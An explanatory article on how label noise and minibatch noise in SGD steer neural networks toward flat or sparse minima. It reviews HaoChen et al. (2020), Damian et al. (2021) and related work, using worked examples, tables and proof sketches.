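# Jason D. Lee and coauthors on SGD noise, label noise and flat minima

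## Why the noise in training matters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Most modern networks have more parameters than the examples can determine, so many settings match the examples perfectly. Some of these settings generalize far better than others, meaning they perform better on new data. All the perfect fits score equally on the training objective, so the training algorithm determines which one the network reaches. Theorists call the algorithm's tendency to reach some fits rather than others implicit regularization, as opposed to explicit regularization, which adds a penalty to the objective, for instance on large weights.

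Randomness in the algorithm is one source of implicit regularization. Jason D. Lee, now an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, published two papers on the subject while at Princeton. Jeff HaoChen, Colin Wei, Lee and Tengyu Ma wrote *Shape Matters* (2020), and Alex Damian, Ma and Lee wrote *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021).

### Loss, steps and batches

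The training loss L(θ) is the average error over the n training examples, where θ stands for all the parameters. When the task is to predict a number y_i, a common error on example i is ½(f_i(θ) − y_i)², where f_i(θ) is the network's output on that example. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

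Computing the full gradient takes a pass through all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was originally meant to be faster, and at each step it uses the average gradient of a random batch of B examples. This adds noise as a side effect, because a batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but any single one differs from it by a random amount. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) puts the usual batch size at 32 to 512 examples. In the lecture *Implicit Bias/Regularization I*, Wu (2025) writes the step as θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + ξ/√B), where ξ is random with mean zero and the same variance as the gradients of individual examples. A batch four times as large therefore halves the noise.

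### Why perfect fits form surfaces

A global minimizer is a parameter setting with the lowest possible training loss, which here is usually zero. A network is overparametrized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Counting equations suggests that the global minimizers of such a network form a continuous set rather than isolated points. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation, f_i(θ) = y_i, which typically removes one dimension from the space of parameters. With n parameters and d examples, n − d dimensions should remain.

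Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for networks built from smooth functions, the set of zero-loss settings is either empty or a smooth surface, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. The surface has dimension n − d, where n is the number of parameters and d is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the surface would have 950,000 dimensions. Cooper also proved that zero-loss settings exist for a class of sufficiently wide networks.

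A surface's dimension does not determine whether it is connected. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites a proof by Nguyen that in sufficiently overparametrized deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, all the global minimizers belong to a single connected set. Cooper's theorem needs smooth activations, so the two results cover different networks. Experiments also suggest that solutions are connected. The straight line between two separately trained solutions often crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths between such solutions along which the loss stays close to zero. This matters for training because an algorithm that has reached zero loss can still move a long way without fitting the data any worse, if something keeps it moving.

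### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, u and v. The network turns an input x into the output uvx, and the only training example has input 1 and label 1. The loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)².

It is zero wherever uv = 1. These points form a curve, because one equation in two parameters leaves one dimension. The curve can have two separate branches because the connectedness theorem does not cover a model this small. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other, and the positive branch is enough here.

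The points on the curve differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small displacement δ the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ, and the eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. Where uv = 1, the Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its determinant, u²v² − 1, is zero, so it has a zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, u² + v². Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved the corresponding formula for vectors u and v.

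Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. If every weight at a minimum receives an independent random nudge of typical size ρ, the loss rises on average by about ρ²/2 times the trace. Some authors instead define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue, which equals the trace in the two-weight model but generally not in larger networks.

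| Weights (u, v) | Loss | Sharpness u² + v² | Loss after adding 0.1 to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 4.25 | 0.02 |
| (4, ¼) | 0 | about 16.1 | 0.08 |

The flattest point is (1, 1), because u² + v² can never be less than 2uv. Sharpness has no upper limit, and at u = 100 it is already above 10,000. Lopsided weights are sharp because a large u magnifies any error in v.

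### Three kinds of noise

Minibatch noise is the randomness that comes from computing the gradient on a sample of the data. With squared error, the gradient for example i is (f_i(θ) − y_i)∇f_i(θ), the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output. If the network fits every example exactly, all these errors are zero, so the gradient of any batch is also zero and there is no minibatch noise. SGD then stops where it is, so if it reached (4, ¼), it would stay there.

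Minibatch noise stops only if the fit is exact. Suppose the two-weight model had two examples with the same input, 1, and the labels 0.8 and 1.2. The best compromise would still be uv = 1, with an average loss of 0.02, but one example would pull the product down and the other would pull it up, so the noise would continue indefinitely.

With label noise, the algorithm deliberately shifts each sampled label by a fresh random amount ε at every step, for instance +σ or −σ with equal chance, before it computes the gradient. At a perfect fit, the gradient for example i is −ε∇f_i(θ), which is zero only if the output does not respond to the weights. In the two-weight model, a step from a point (u, v) on the curve leads to (u + ηεv, v + ηεu). With ηε = 0.01, the point (1, 1) moves to (1.01, 1.01), and (4, ¼) moves to (4.0025, 0.29). The squared length of the jump is (ηε)²(u² + v²), so it is proportional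 to the sharpness.

The noise covariance is the matrix that gives the size of the noise in each direction, and its "shape" is how that size varies with direction and position. For label noise at a zero-loss point, Damian and colleagues show that the covariance is a constant multiple of the Hessian, so the noise is large in directions where the loss curves sharply and absent in flat ones.

Gaussian noise here means noise that has the same size in every direction, whatever the current parameters. Like label noise, it persists when the model fits the training data perfectly, so persistence alone cannot explain any difference between them. The shape of the noise is the obvious remaining candidate.

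HaoChen and colleagues study label noise partly because minibatch noise vanishes when a model fits its training data perfectly. If minibatch SGD starts at a bad perfect fit, it stays there, so a theory of it has to account for where training began. Label noise persists at a perfect fit, which makes the mathematics more tractable. Label noise also reproduced the benefits of minibatch noise in their experiments, and engineers already used it when training with very large batches. Their theorem does not yet cover SGD as most people run it, but they offer it as a possible route to understanding minibatch noise, or to replacing it with something more robust.

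### Where the idea of flat minima came from

Interest in flat minima predates interest in SGD noise. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalize better, in a conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and at greater length in the journal article *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, because small rounding errors do less damage to the fit. A network that takes fewer bits to write down is simpler, and the principle of minimum description length holds that simpler models generalize better. Their algorithm explicitly searched for flat regions by looking for a large box in weight space within which the error stays tolerable. They did not suggest that ordinary training would find such regions unaided.

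Their measure of flatness also differs from the trace. It depends on the volume of the box, which is the same all along the curve in the two-weight model. If the output may change by 0.1, their formula allows an error of 0.05 in each weight at (1, 1), and errors of 0.2 in u and 0.0125 in v at (4, ¼). The product of the two errors is 0.0025 in both cases. The original argument for flatness therefore gives no reason to prefer (1, 1), even though the sharpness there is about an eighth of that at (4, ¼).

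The link to SGD became prominent with Keskar and colleagues. They trained six networks, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches holding a tenth of the training data. All the networks reached more than 98% accuracy on the training data, but those trained with large batches did worse on test data. The gap in test accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits to about 5 points for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes (63.1% with small batches against 57.8% with large ones). The large-batch solutions were also much sharper. On a measure based on the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, the same deep network scored 12.8 with small batches and 421.8 with large ones. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one, where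 the noise is too weak to push them out.

Changing the batch size changed both the sharpness and the test accuracy, so the experiment showed a correlation but could not show that one caused the other. A follow-up, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), argued that large batches do little harm if training goes on long enough, with a larger learning rate and some added noise. This weakens the case against large batches themselves but leaves a role for noise.

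### Two questions and two claims

By 2020, most theory of SGD noise dealt with its scale, which the learning rate and batch size control. HaoChen and colleagues showed that, in a simple regression model, the shape of the noise can by itself decide how well the final solution generalizes. Label noise recovers a sparse solution (one with few nonzero weights) in that model, while Gaussian noise does not. Guy Blanc and colleagues had earlier described the effect of label noise only in the immediate neighbourhood of a minimizer. Damian and colleagues studied it in general models over a whole training run, and found that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness.

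Neither paper proves what people often take the phrase "SGD finds flat minima" to imply. Wu splits the popular "flat minima hypothesis" into two claims: SGD converges to flatter minima, and flatter minima generalize better. The second claim compares solutions regardless of how they were found, so it could be true even if SGD didn't favor flat minima at all. In the two-weight model, moving to a flatter minimum doesn't improve generalization, because every point on the curve computes the same function, f(x) = x. An algorithm that slid from (4, ¼) to (1, 1) would cut the sharpness by a factor of eight without changing any predictions.

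The 2021 theorem supports the first claim for label noise, while the 2020 theorem concerns generalization directly, without arguing from flatness. Later work has challenged both claims. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, 2026) solved a model in which SGD favours the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong across all outputs. On the second claim, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, 2025) found that image classifiers trained with standard regularization methods often reached sharper minima than unregularized ones and still generalized better.

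## Label noise against Gaussian noise in a sparse regression model

HaoChen and colleagues studied a model in which, unlike in the two-weight model, solutions that fit the training data perfectly make different predictions on new data. One of these solutions is the ground truth, but many others generalize badly.

### The model

The input x is a list of d numbers, and the model has one weight for each of them. Its output is

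f(x) = ⟨v², x⟩ = v₁²x₁ + … + v_d²x_d,

where v² means that each weight is squared separately. The output is linear in x, with coefficients v_k², but it is not linear in the weights. This matters for the noise. In ordinary linear regression the gradient of the output is x whatever the weights are, so label noise has the same covariance everywhere. Here the derivative with respect to v_k is 2v_k x_k, so the noise in each weight is proportional to the weight itself.

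A true weight vector v* generates the labels without error. Only r of its d entries are nonzero, and each equals 1. The n inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and n is far smaller than d, so the data alone do not determine v*. If v* is known to be sparse, the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, can recover it from roughly r examples. HaoChen and colleagues asked whether noise could also make it possible to recover v*, with no penalty in the loss.

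Training starts with every weight equal to τ, which may be large. Each step picks one example, shifts its label by s = ±δ and updates every weight:

v_k ← v_k − η(f(x) − y)x_k v_k + ηs x_k v_k.

Both corrections contain v_k as a factor, so each step multiplies every weight by a random number.

### Why multiplicative noise shrinks the weights

The paper's simplest illustration omits the gradient and uses a single weight, which starts at v = 1 and follows the random walk v ← v(1 ± η). With η = 0.5, each step multiplies v by 1.5 or 0.5, so an up step and a down step together multiply it by 0.75. After two steps, the four equally likely values are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is still 1, but three of them are below 1. After ten up steps and ten down steps, v is about 0.056. A typical path shrinks toward zero, while rare paths grow large enough to keep the average at 1.

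The proof tracks √v instead of v. The square root flattens as v grows, so a fall in v lowers √v by more than an equal rise increases it. With η = 0.5, the expected value of √v drops by about 3.4% at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 0.03. Since √v is never negative, an average this small means it is rarely large, so v is almost certainly small.

With Gaussian noise, the update is v ← v + ηξ, where ξ is a standard normal draw, so the weight v follows a form of Brownian motion. Its mean also stays at 1, but its steps are as large near zero as anywhere else, so it doesn't stay there. Its variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and it never converges.

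When a model has many weights, the noise on each needs to be proportional to that weight's size. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.01, and an algorithm gives both noise equal to a tenth of the length of the whole vector. The noise is then about a tenth of the large weight but ten times the small one, so the small weight cannot stay small. Label noise disturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which lets some weights vanish while others remain.

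### Recovery in three stages

Without noise, gradient descent from a large starting point trains in the kernel regime, where the parameters barely move and the network behaves like a fixed linear model. Gradient descent reaches the perfect fit whose coefficients are closest to the starting ones. When τ is large, that fit can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that label noise avoids this outcome. For any starting scale τ, if n is at least of order r² and δ is at least of order τ²d², then SGD with label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule brings every weight within any chosen error ε of its true value, with probability at least 0.9. The schedule has three stages, shown here without constants or logarithmic factors.

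| Learning rate | Number of steps | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1/δ | 1 | every weight is at most 1/d |
| 1/δ² | δ² | true nonzero weights are within 0.1 of 1, and the others are close to zero |
| ε²/δ² | δ²/ε² | every weight is within ε of the truth |

At the highest learning rate, noise dominates the gradient and shrinks all the weights, as in the random walk. This erases the influence of the starting point. Each step multiplies a weight by a positive number, so no weight reaches zero. The weights that are nonzero in the true solution can therefore still grow back.

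Lowering the learning rate weakens the noise relative to the gradient. The gradient is now stronger than the shrinking effect for the r weights in the true solution, so they grow towards 1, while the shrinking effect remains stronger for the rest. The last reduction in the learning rate removes most of the remaining error. Earlier proofs for gradient descent without noise needed starting weights smaller than the target error ε, whereas here the weights need only be below about 1/d when the second stage begins.

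### How much noise the proof needs

The condition on δ comes from the first stage. In each step, noise reduces the expected sum of the square roots of the weights by a fraction of order η²δ², while the gradient can increase it by a fraction of up to order ητ²d². The noise therefore outweighs the gradient only if η is above about τ²d²/δ². The learning rate must also stay below about 1/δ, or a single step could turn a weight negative. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least of order τ²d².

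This noise is far larger than the labels. With 100 dimensions and starting weights of 1, τ²d² is 10,000, while the labels have a typical size of about 2 when r = 5. The paper's experiment on a problem of this size used δ = 1.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, showed that much weaker noise is enough. They analysed a continuous-time version of the same model and found that label noise acts like a lasso penalty, with each coefficient weighted by the average square of its input. Stronger label noise or a higher learning rate strengthens the penalty, and if it is too strong, all the coefficients go to zero. At moderate noise, and under conditions on the data, the coefficients that are zero in the true solution vanish exponentially fast, and the others fluctuate close to their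 true values. The 2020 schedule has to lower the learning rate because its first stage, continued indefinitely, would erase the true coefficients too.

Their experiment had 100 dimensions, 40 examples and four nonzero coefficients. Gradient descent and minibatch SGD both missed the sparse solution, and both found it once label noise was added.

### Why Gaussian noise fails

Gradient descent with Gaussian noise is known as Langevin dynamics. When the learning rate is small, it normally settles into a distribution over the weights v with density proportional to e^(−λL(v)), where L is the training loss and λ is larger when the noise is weaker. A density must have a finite total, so this distribution exists only if the integral of e^(−λL(v)) over all weights is finite.

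The second theorem of HaoChen and colleagues assumes that the ground truth is v* = 0, the easiest case, and that n is at most d/3. With probability at least 0.9 over the data, the integral is infinite for every λ, so no long-run distribution exists.

Weak Gaussian noise can fail to concentrate at v = 0, even though it is the flattest minimizer, because there are so many sharper minimizers far from the origin that together they outweigh it. In a two-dimensional example with a single training input (1, −1) and label 0, the loss is ¼(v₁² − v₂²)², which is zero at every point (t, t). Far from the origin, the strip of low loss around this line has a width proportional to 1/t. The integral of 1/t along an endless line is infinite, so the strip has infinite area. In higher dimensions, the minimizers can spread in d − n directions, and the same effect makes the integral infinite when d is more than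 2n.

Adding a penalty c‖v‖² to the loss, for any positive c, would make the integral finite, because it multiplies the integrand by e^(−λc‖v‖²), which falls off fast enough. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, has this effect. The theorem therefore covers only Gaussian noise without weight decay, and leaves open how well the two would work together. It also describes training that continues forever at a fixed noise level, rather than a run that stops early or gradually reduces the noise.

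HaoChen and colleagues explain the contrast by separating two effects of noise. Noise of any shape can push the parameters out of sharp minima, and noise that depends on the parameters also makes them drift to where the noise is weaker. Gaussian noise has only the first effect, which is too weak in this model to offset the volume of bad minimizers.

### Why flat solutions are sparse here

In this model, flatness and sparsity are directly related. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is

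2(m₁v₁² + … + m_d v_d²),

where m_k is the average of x_k² over the training examples. For standard normal inputs and enough examples, every m_k is close to 1. Sharpness is then about twice the sum of the coefficients v_k². Since none of them is negative, this sum is their ℓ1 norm, the quantity that the lasso penalizes. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, used this link to reduce the number of examples that label noise needs from order r² to order r log d.

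*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) includes a small problem that illustrates the link. It has two examples, with inputs (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and here both labels are 1. Every m_k is 1. The table compares three of the perfect fits.

| Coefficients v² | Sum | Sharpness (trace) | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.5) | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
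| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The sparsest fit has the lowest trace. The fit in the middle row has the smallest sum of squared coefficients and uses all three inputs. Preferring a small ℓ1 norm therefore leads to a different fit than preferring a small Euclidean norm.

The order reverses in the last column, where the sparsest fit is the sharpest as measured by the largest eigenvalue. Sanyal and colleagues found that large learning rates in gradient descent can favour solutions that are flatter by this measure but less sparse. In this model, flatter solutions are therefore sparser when flatness is measured by the trace. The trace is also the measure that matters for label noise, because the noise's total variance at a perfect fit is proportional to it. Preferences for weak noise and low sharpness coincide here, though they can conflict in other models.

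The link also depends on the data. If some inputs vary much more than others, the m_k differ and the flattest solution minimizes a weighted sum, which need not favour the true coefficients. If the true coefficients are not sparse, a preference for sparse solutions may do harm. Damian and colleagues state both assumptions, sparse true coefficients and evenly scaled inputs, when they describe the 2020 result.

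### The experiments

HaoChen and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic problem with 100 dimensions, 40 examples and five nonzero entries, starting with every weight at 1. They compared gradient descent without noise to versions with label noise, simulated minibatch noise and Gaussian noise. They simulated the noise from a batch of one example by adding the difference between the gradients of two random examples to the full gradient. Label noise and minibatch noise both led to better solutions than Gaussian noise, even though they tuned the strength of the Gaussian noise and ran it for 1.2 million steps instead of 300,000. With Gaussian noise the weights eventually diverged, as the second theorem would suggest.

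Only the label-noise run used a falling learning rate, so its comparison with Gaussian noise doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. But the minibatch run kept a constant rate and still beat Gaussian noise, so the schedule cannot be the whole explanation. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, by contrast, found that minibatch SGD missed the sparse solution. How much minibatch noise helps probably depends on how far it moves the weights before it fades.

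The second experiment used VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, with small batches of 26 images and large batches of 256. To isolate the effect of noise, the authors turned off weight decay and BatchNorm, which rescales a network's internal signals. They introduced label noise by replacing each label with a random one, initially with probability 0.1, and by adding random noise to the gradient at the network's outputs. They reduced both kinds of noise whenever they lowered the learning rate.

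Label noise brought large-batch training up to the accuracy of small-batch training. The paper's figure caption puts the gain at about 15 percentage points, while its appendix puts the gap at about 13. Gaussian noise, with its strength tuned, raised accuracy by only about 2 points. All the runs took the same number of steps, so the large-batch runs processed about ten times as many images, and too little training cannot explain their lower accuracy. But they used the same learning rate as the small-batch runs, and *Train longer, generalize better* had recommended a larger one for large batches. The runs also used no weight decay or BatchNorm, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training.

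The experiment shows that the shape of the noise matters in a real network, but it does not test the paper's explanation, because the 19-layer network has no known sparse ground truth to recover and its weights do not enter the output as simple squares.

### Networks with two layers

Later work has extended the theory to networks with more structure. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied networks that multiply the input by two successive layers of weights, with no nonlinear step between them. Training updates both layers. Each hidden unit i has a vector of incoming weights w_i and a single outgoing weight a_i. They start the network in the kernel regime and prove that label noise drives it out of that regime.

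The mechanism again involves shrinking weights. Label noise makes a_i jump back and forth. While a_i is small, each jump reduces ‖w_i‖² − a_i² by about the square of the jump, so the incoming weights gradually shrink. Label noise keeps this going indefinitely, whereas without it the jumps and the shrinking fade as the network fits the data. In the theorem, the time to leave the kernel regime is inversely proportional to the variance of the label noise.

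Once the weights are small, the incoming weights of the hidden units turn towards the true solution and the network converges to it. Zhang and colleagues analysed this second phase with plain gradient descent, so their proof does not cover a whole training run with label noise. The theory also requires a very wide network and a very small learning rate.

They also tested label noise on ResNet-18, another image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Randomly changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary SGD. The networks trained with label noise also kept more of their accuracy after losing a given share of their weights, which suggests that their solutions were sparser. The accuracy gain was far smaller than in the VGG19 experiment, whose baseline was large-batch training, which has much less minibatch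 noise.

Label noise can also help when the useful part of the data is weak. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025), Huang, Han and colleagues studied a two-label classification problem in which one part of each input contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the label, and the other part is random. A network can fit the training data by learning the pattern or by memorizing the random parts. They proved that when the pattern is weak and the dimension is high, a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent memorizes the random parts. Its training loss becomes as small as desired, but its test error stays at or above 24%, compared with 50% for guessing.

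Flipping a small share of the labels at random in every step reverses the result. The training loss no longer approaches zero, but the test error becomes very small. Constant flipping caps memorization at a fixed level, while the network keeps learning the pattern that all the examples share. The argument does not rely on flatness or on a sparse truth. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG19, on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise. Label noise improved test accuracy at every level of image noise, and the improvement was larger for noisier images.

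## The proof that label noise leads to flat minima

The sparse regression proof relies on the noise in each weight being proportional to the weight itself. General networks lack this property, but Damian and colleagues proved that label noise still leads them to flatter solutions. They built on a 2019 result that covered only very small movements.

### The local result

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked whether SGD with label noise stays near a given perfect fit or moves away from it. The answer depends on the average squared length of the gradient ∇f_i(θ) over the training examples, which equals the sharpness at a perfect fit.

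They looked at the directions in which the parameters can move without worsening the fit. If the sharpness has a slope in any of these directions, SGD with label noise and learning rate η moves the parameters a distance of order η^0.4 within η^−1.6 steps, and the sharpness falls by a similar amount. If it has no slope in any of them, the parameters stay within order η^0.44 of where they were, which is a smaller distance when η is small. Both statements hold with probability close to 1 if η is small enough.

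If we ignore constants, a learning rate of 0.0001 gives a movement of 0.025 after 2.5 million steps. Damian and colleagues point out that, in high dimensions, the theorem requires a learning rate so small that the movement cannot noticeably change the model's predictions.

The experiments of Blanc and colleagues suggested a much larger effect. In one, SGD had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. It soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements went to zero only with label noise, and this took much longer. In another, they trained two-layer networks on 12 points in the plane. The fitted curve depended heavily on the random starting weights without label noise, but with it the networks learned simple curves that joined the points with few unnecessary bends.

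They also observed that label noise of ±σ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset containing every example twice, once with the label y + σ and once with y − σ. The earlier example with labels 0.8 and 1.2 is therefore equivalent to label noise with σ = 0.2. Minibatch noise can have the same effect as label noise if the data contain contradictions that no model can fit.

### The regularizer

In the 2021 paper, each batch holds B examples and the label noise is ±σ. Damian and colleagues showed that, apart from small oscillations, the path of SGD then follows gradient descent on a different loss, L(θ) + λR(θ), where

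λ = ησ²/B and R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − (η/2)∇²L(θ)).

The logarithm of a matrix acts on each eigenvalue separately. An eigenvalue h of the Hessian therefore contributes −(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) to R, which expands to

h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

When η is small, only the first term matters and R is a quarter of the sharpness. The strength λ grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

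The later terms make R depend on how the curvature is distributed. The table compares two Hessians with the same trace, 20.

| Learning rate η | R for eigenvalues (10, 10) | R for eigenvalues (18, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 12.0 |

Large steps therefore penalize the largest eigenvalue more heavily. As η approaches 2 divided by that eigenvalue, where gradient descent becomes unstable, the eigenvalue's contribution to R grows without limit and far exceeds all the others. R thus measures the trace at low learning rates and the largest eigenvalue at high ones.

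This can change which solution is best. In the two-example sparse problem of Sanyal and colleagues, the sparsest fit has the lowest trace but the highest top eigenvalue. By direct calculation, it minimizes R only up to a learning rate of about 0.59. Above that, a fit that uses all three inputs minimizes R.

### How oscillation becomes drift

The parameters drift even though the gradient is zero at a perfect fit and the label noise averages to zero. The explanation starts with how the parameters oscillate.

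Take a perfect fit θ* and a direction in which the loss has curvature h. If the parameters are a distance ξ from θ* in that direction, a gradient step multiplies ξ by 1 − ηh, which pulls it towards zero. The label noise then adds a random amount with variance ηλh. These two effects balance when the variance V of ξ satisfies

V = (1 − ηh)²V + ηλh, which gives V = λ/(2 − ηh).

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines random kicks with a steady pull back to the centre. For small η, V is about λ/2 in every direction with nonzero curvature, because sharper directions have stronger noise but also a stronger pull. Directions with zero curvature have no noise and no pull.

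A parameter that oscillates with variance V across a valley of curvature h has an average loss of ½hV, although the loss at the bottom is zero. If the valley widens further along, the same oscillation raises the average loss less there. This effect enters the gradient through the third derivative of the loss, which measures how the curvature changes from place to place. Averaged over the oscillation, the extra term in the gradient is ½V times the slope of h. Substituting V = λ/(2 − ηh) and summing over the directions gives exactly λ∇R.

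In sharp directions, the ordinary pull towards the minimum cancels this small push. Along the surface of perfect fits there is no such pull, so the push accumulates and moves the parameters towards lower R. Each step moves them by about ηλ times the slope of R. With a fixed batch size and noise level, this distance is proportional to η², so a visible change takes about 1/η² steps.

### A check on the two-weight model

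The two-weight model makes it possible to check the drift by hand. Take a batch size of 1, and let r = uv − 1 − ε be the error measured against the noisy label. The update is

u ← u − ηrv, v ← v − ηru.

Squaring both lines and subtracting cancels the terms in ηruv and shows that each step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². The imbalance is zero at the flattest point, (1, 1). Label noise keeps r away from zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. Without label noise, r goes to zero as the model fits its example, and the imbalance stops changing.

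The oscillation formula gives the speed of the drift. Near a perfect fit with sharpness T, r² averages 2σ²/(2 − ηT). At (2, ½) the sharpness is 4.25, so with η = 0.1 and σ = 1 the average is about 1.27, and the imbalance falls by about 1.3% a step. The imbalance halves in just under 60 steps, by which time the sharpness is about 2.7. These numbers are rough because noise this strong makes uv stray from 1 by about 0.5. With σ = 0.1 the approximation is much better, but the drift is a hundred times slower.

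As gradient descent on L + λR moves along the curve uv = 1, it shrinks the imbalance by a fraction 2η²σ²/(2 − ηT) per step. This matches the direct calculation, including the correction for large learning rates.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studied this model with normally distributed label noise. For weak noise near (1, 1), the imbalance shrinks at a rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) per step, which matches the formula above with T = 2. Hofmann describes the factor 1/(1 − η) as an effect of finite steps that continuous-time analyses miss. Theories that let η go to zero do miss it, but the 2021 regularizer depends on η and already contains the factor.

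Hofmann's paper also covers the region near η = 1, where the point (1, 1) becomes unstable and the formula wrongly predicts an infinite rate. Its approximation for this region gives a rate of about 0.68σ at η = 1, and simulations came closer to the prediction as the noise weakened.

### Chaining the local arguments

The drift calculation uses the derivatives of the loss at a fixed point θ*, so it is accurate only near θ*. Damian and colleagues therefore follow the parameters for a limited time and show that their position splits into three parts: the path of gradient descent on L + λR, the random oscillation, and an error. The error is at most one eighth of the distance the proof allows the path to cover. They then choose a new reference point further along the path and repeat the argument, carrying the oscillation over into the next stretch.

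Each stretch lowers the regularized loss L + λR by at least a fixed amount, unless the parameters are already near a stationary point, where the gradient of this loss is close to zero. The total possible decrease is limited, so the parameters must get near such a point after a limited number of stretches.

The local proof of Blanc and colleagues could not simply be repeated, because it set the learning rate according to the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero curvatures, and this ratio can grow during training. The new proof bounds the errors from small curvatures directly, so one learning rate works throughout. It also has to control minibatch noise, which is much weaker than label noise near a perfect fit.

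### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 1, if training starts close enough to a point of almost zero loss, and λ is small enough, then with high probability SGD with label noise passes close to an approximate stationary point of L/λ + R within a bounded number of steps. Dividing the loss by λ keeps R from becoming negligible. When λ is very small, every perfect fit is almost stationary for L + λR, so reaching one would not be evidence of flatness.

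The theorem has several conditions:

- The network's output must vary smoothly with its parameters. ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero, violates this, though smooth substitutes exist.
- The learning rate must be clearly below 2/ℓ, where ℓ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at perfect fits.
- The loss must not be too flat just above zero. Where L is small, it must be at most a constant times ‖∇L‖^(1+δ), for some δ between 0 and ½.

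A very broad class of functions satisfies the last condition for some δ, but δ strongly affects the speed. At δ = ½, finding a point where the gradient of L/λ + R is at most ε can take on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, which is a million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The bound becomes arbitrarily bad as δ approaches zero.

The theorem requires training to start near zero loss. The paper's appendix adapts an earlier proof, which Lee co-wrote, to show that a sufficiently wide network can reach such a point in the kernel regime despite label noise. The theorem then describes training from that point on.

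The theorem guarantees only that the parameters visit a stationary point of the regularized loss, and they may move on afterwards. That point may not be the flattest minimum, because it can be another local minimum or even a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. On the positive branch of the two-weight model, R has only one stationary point, (1, 1), so the difference between a stationary point and the flattest minimum doesn't matter there, but it might in a large network.

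### Classification and momentum

The theorem extends to classification with two labels, +1 and −1, when the algorithm flips each label with probability p at every step. Without flips, the logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow and never reaches its minimum. The flips raise the expected loss for very confident outputs, so the expected loss has a minimum at a finite output. For p = 0.2, this output is log 4, or about 1.39, in the direction of the correct label. The noise around this point has the same form as in regression, so the rest of the proof still applies.

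Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, increases λ by a factor of 1/(1 − β). The common choice β = 0.9 makes the regularization ten times as strong. The regularizer becomes

R(θ) = −((1 + β)/2η) tr log(1 − (η/(2(1 + β)))∇²L(θ)),

which for small η is again a quarter of the sharpness. The main text of the paper prints this formula without the leading minus sign, which would make it reward sharpness, but the derivation in the appendix requires the sign. For momentum, Damian and colleagues state only the local part of the argument, not a counterpart of Theorem 1.

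They also analysed noise with other covariances. The local argument still works, but the quantity that the drift reduces can change from point to point, so there may be no single regularizer for the whole training run.

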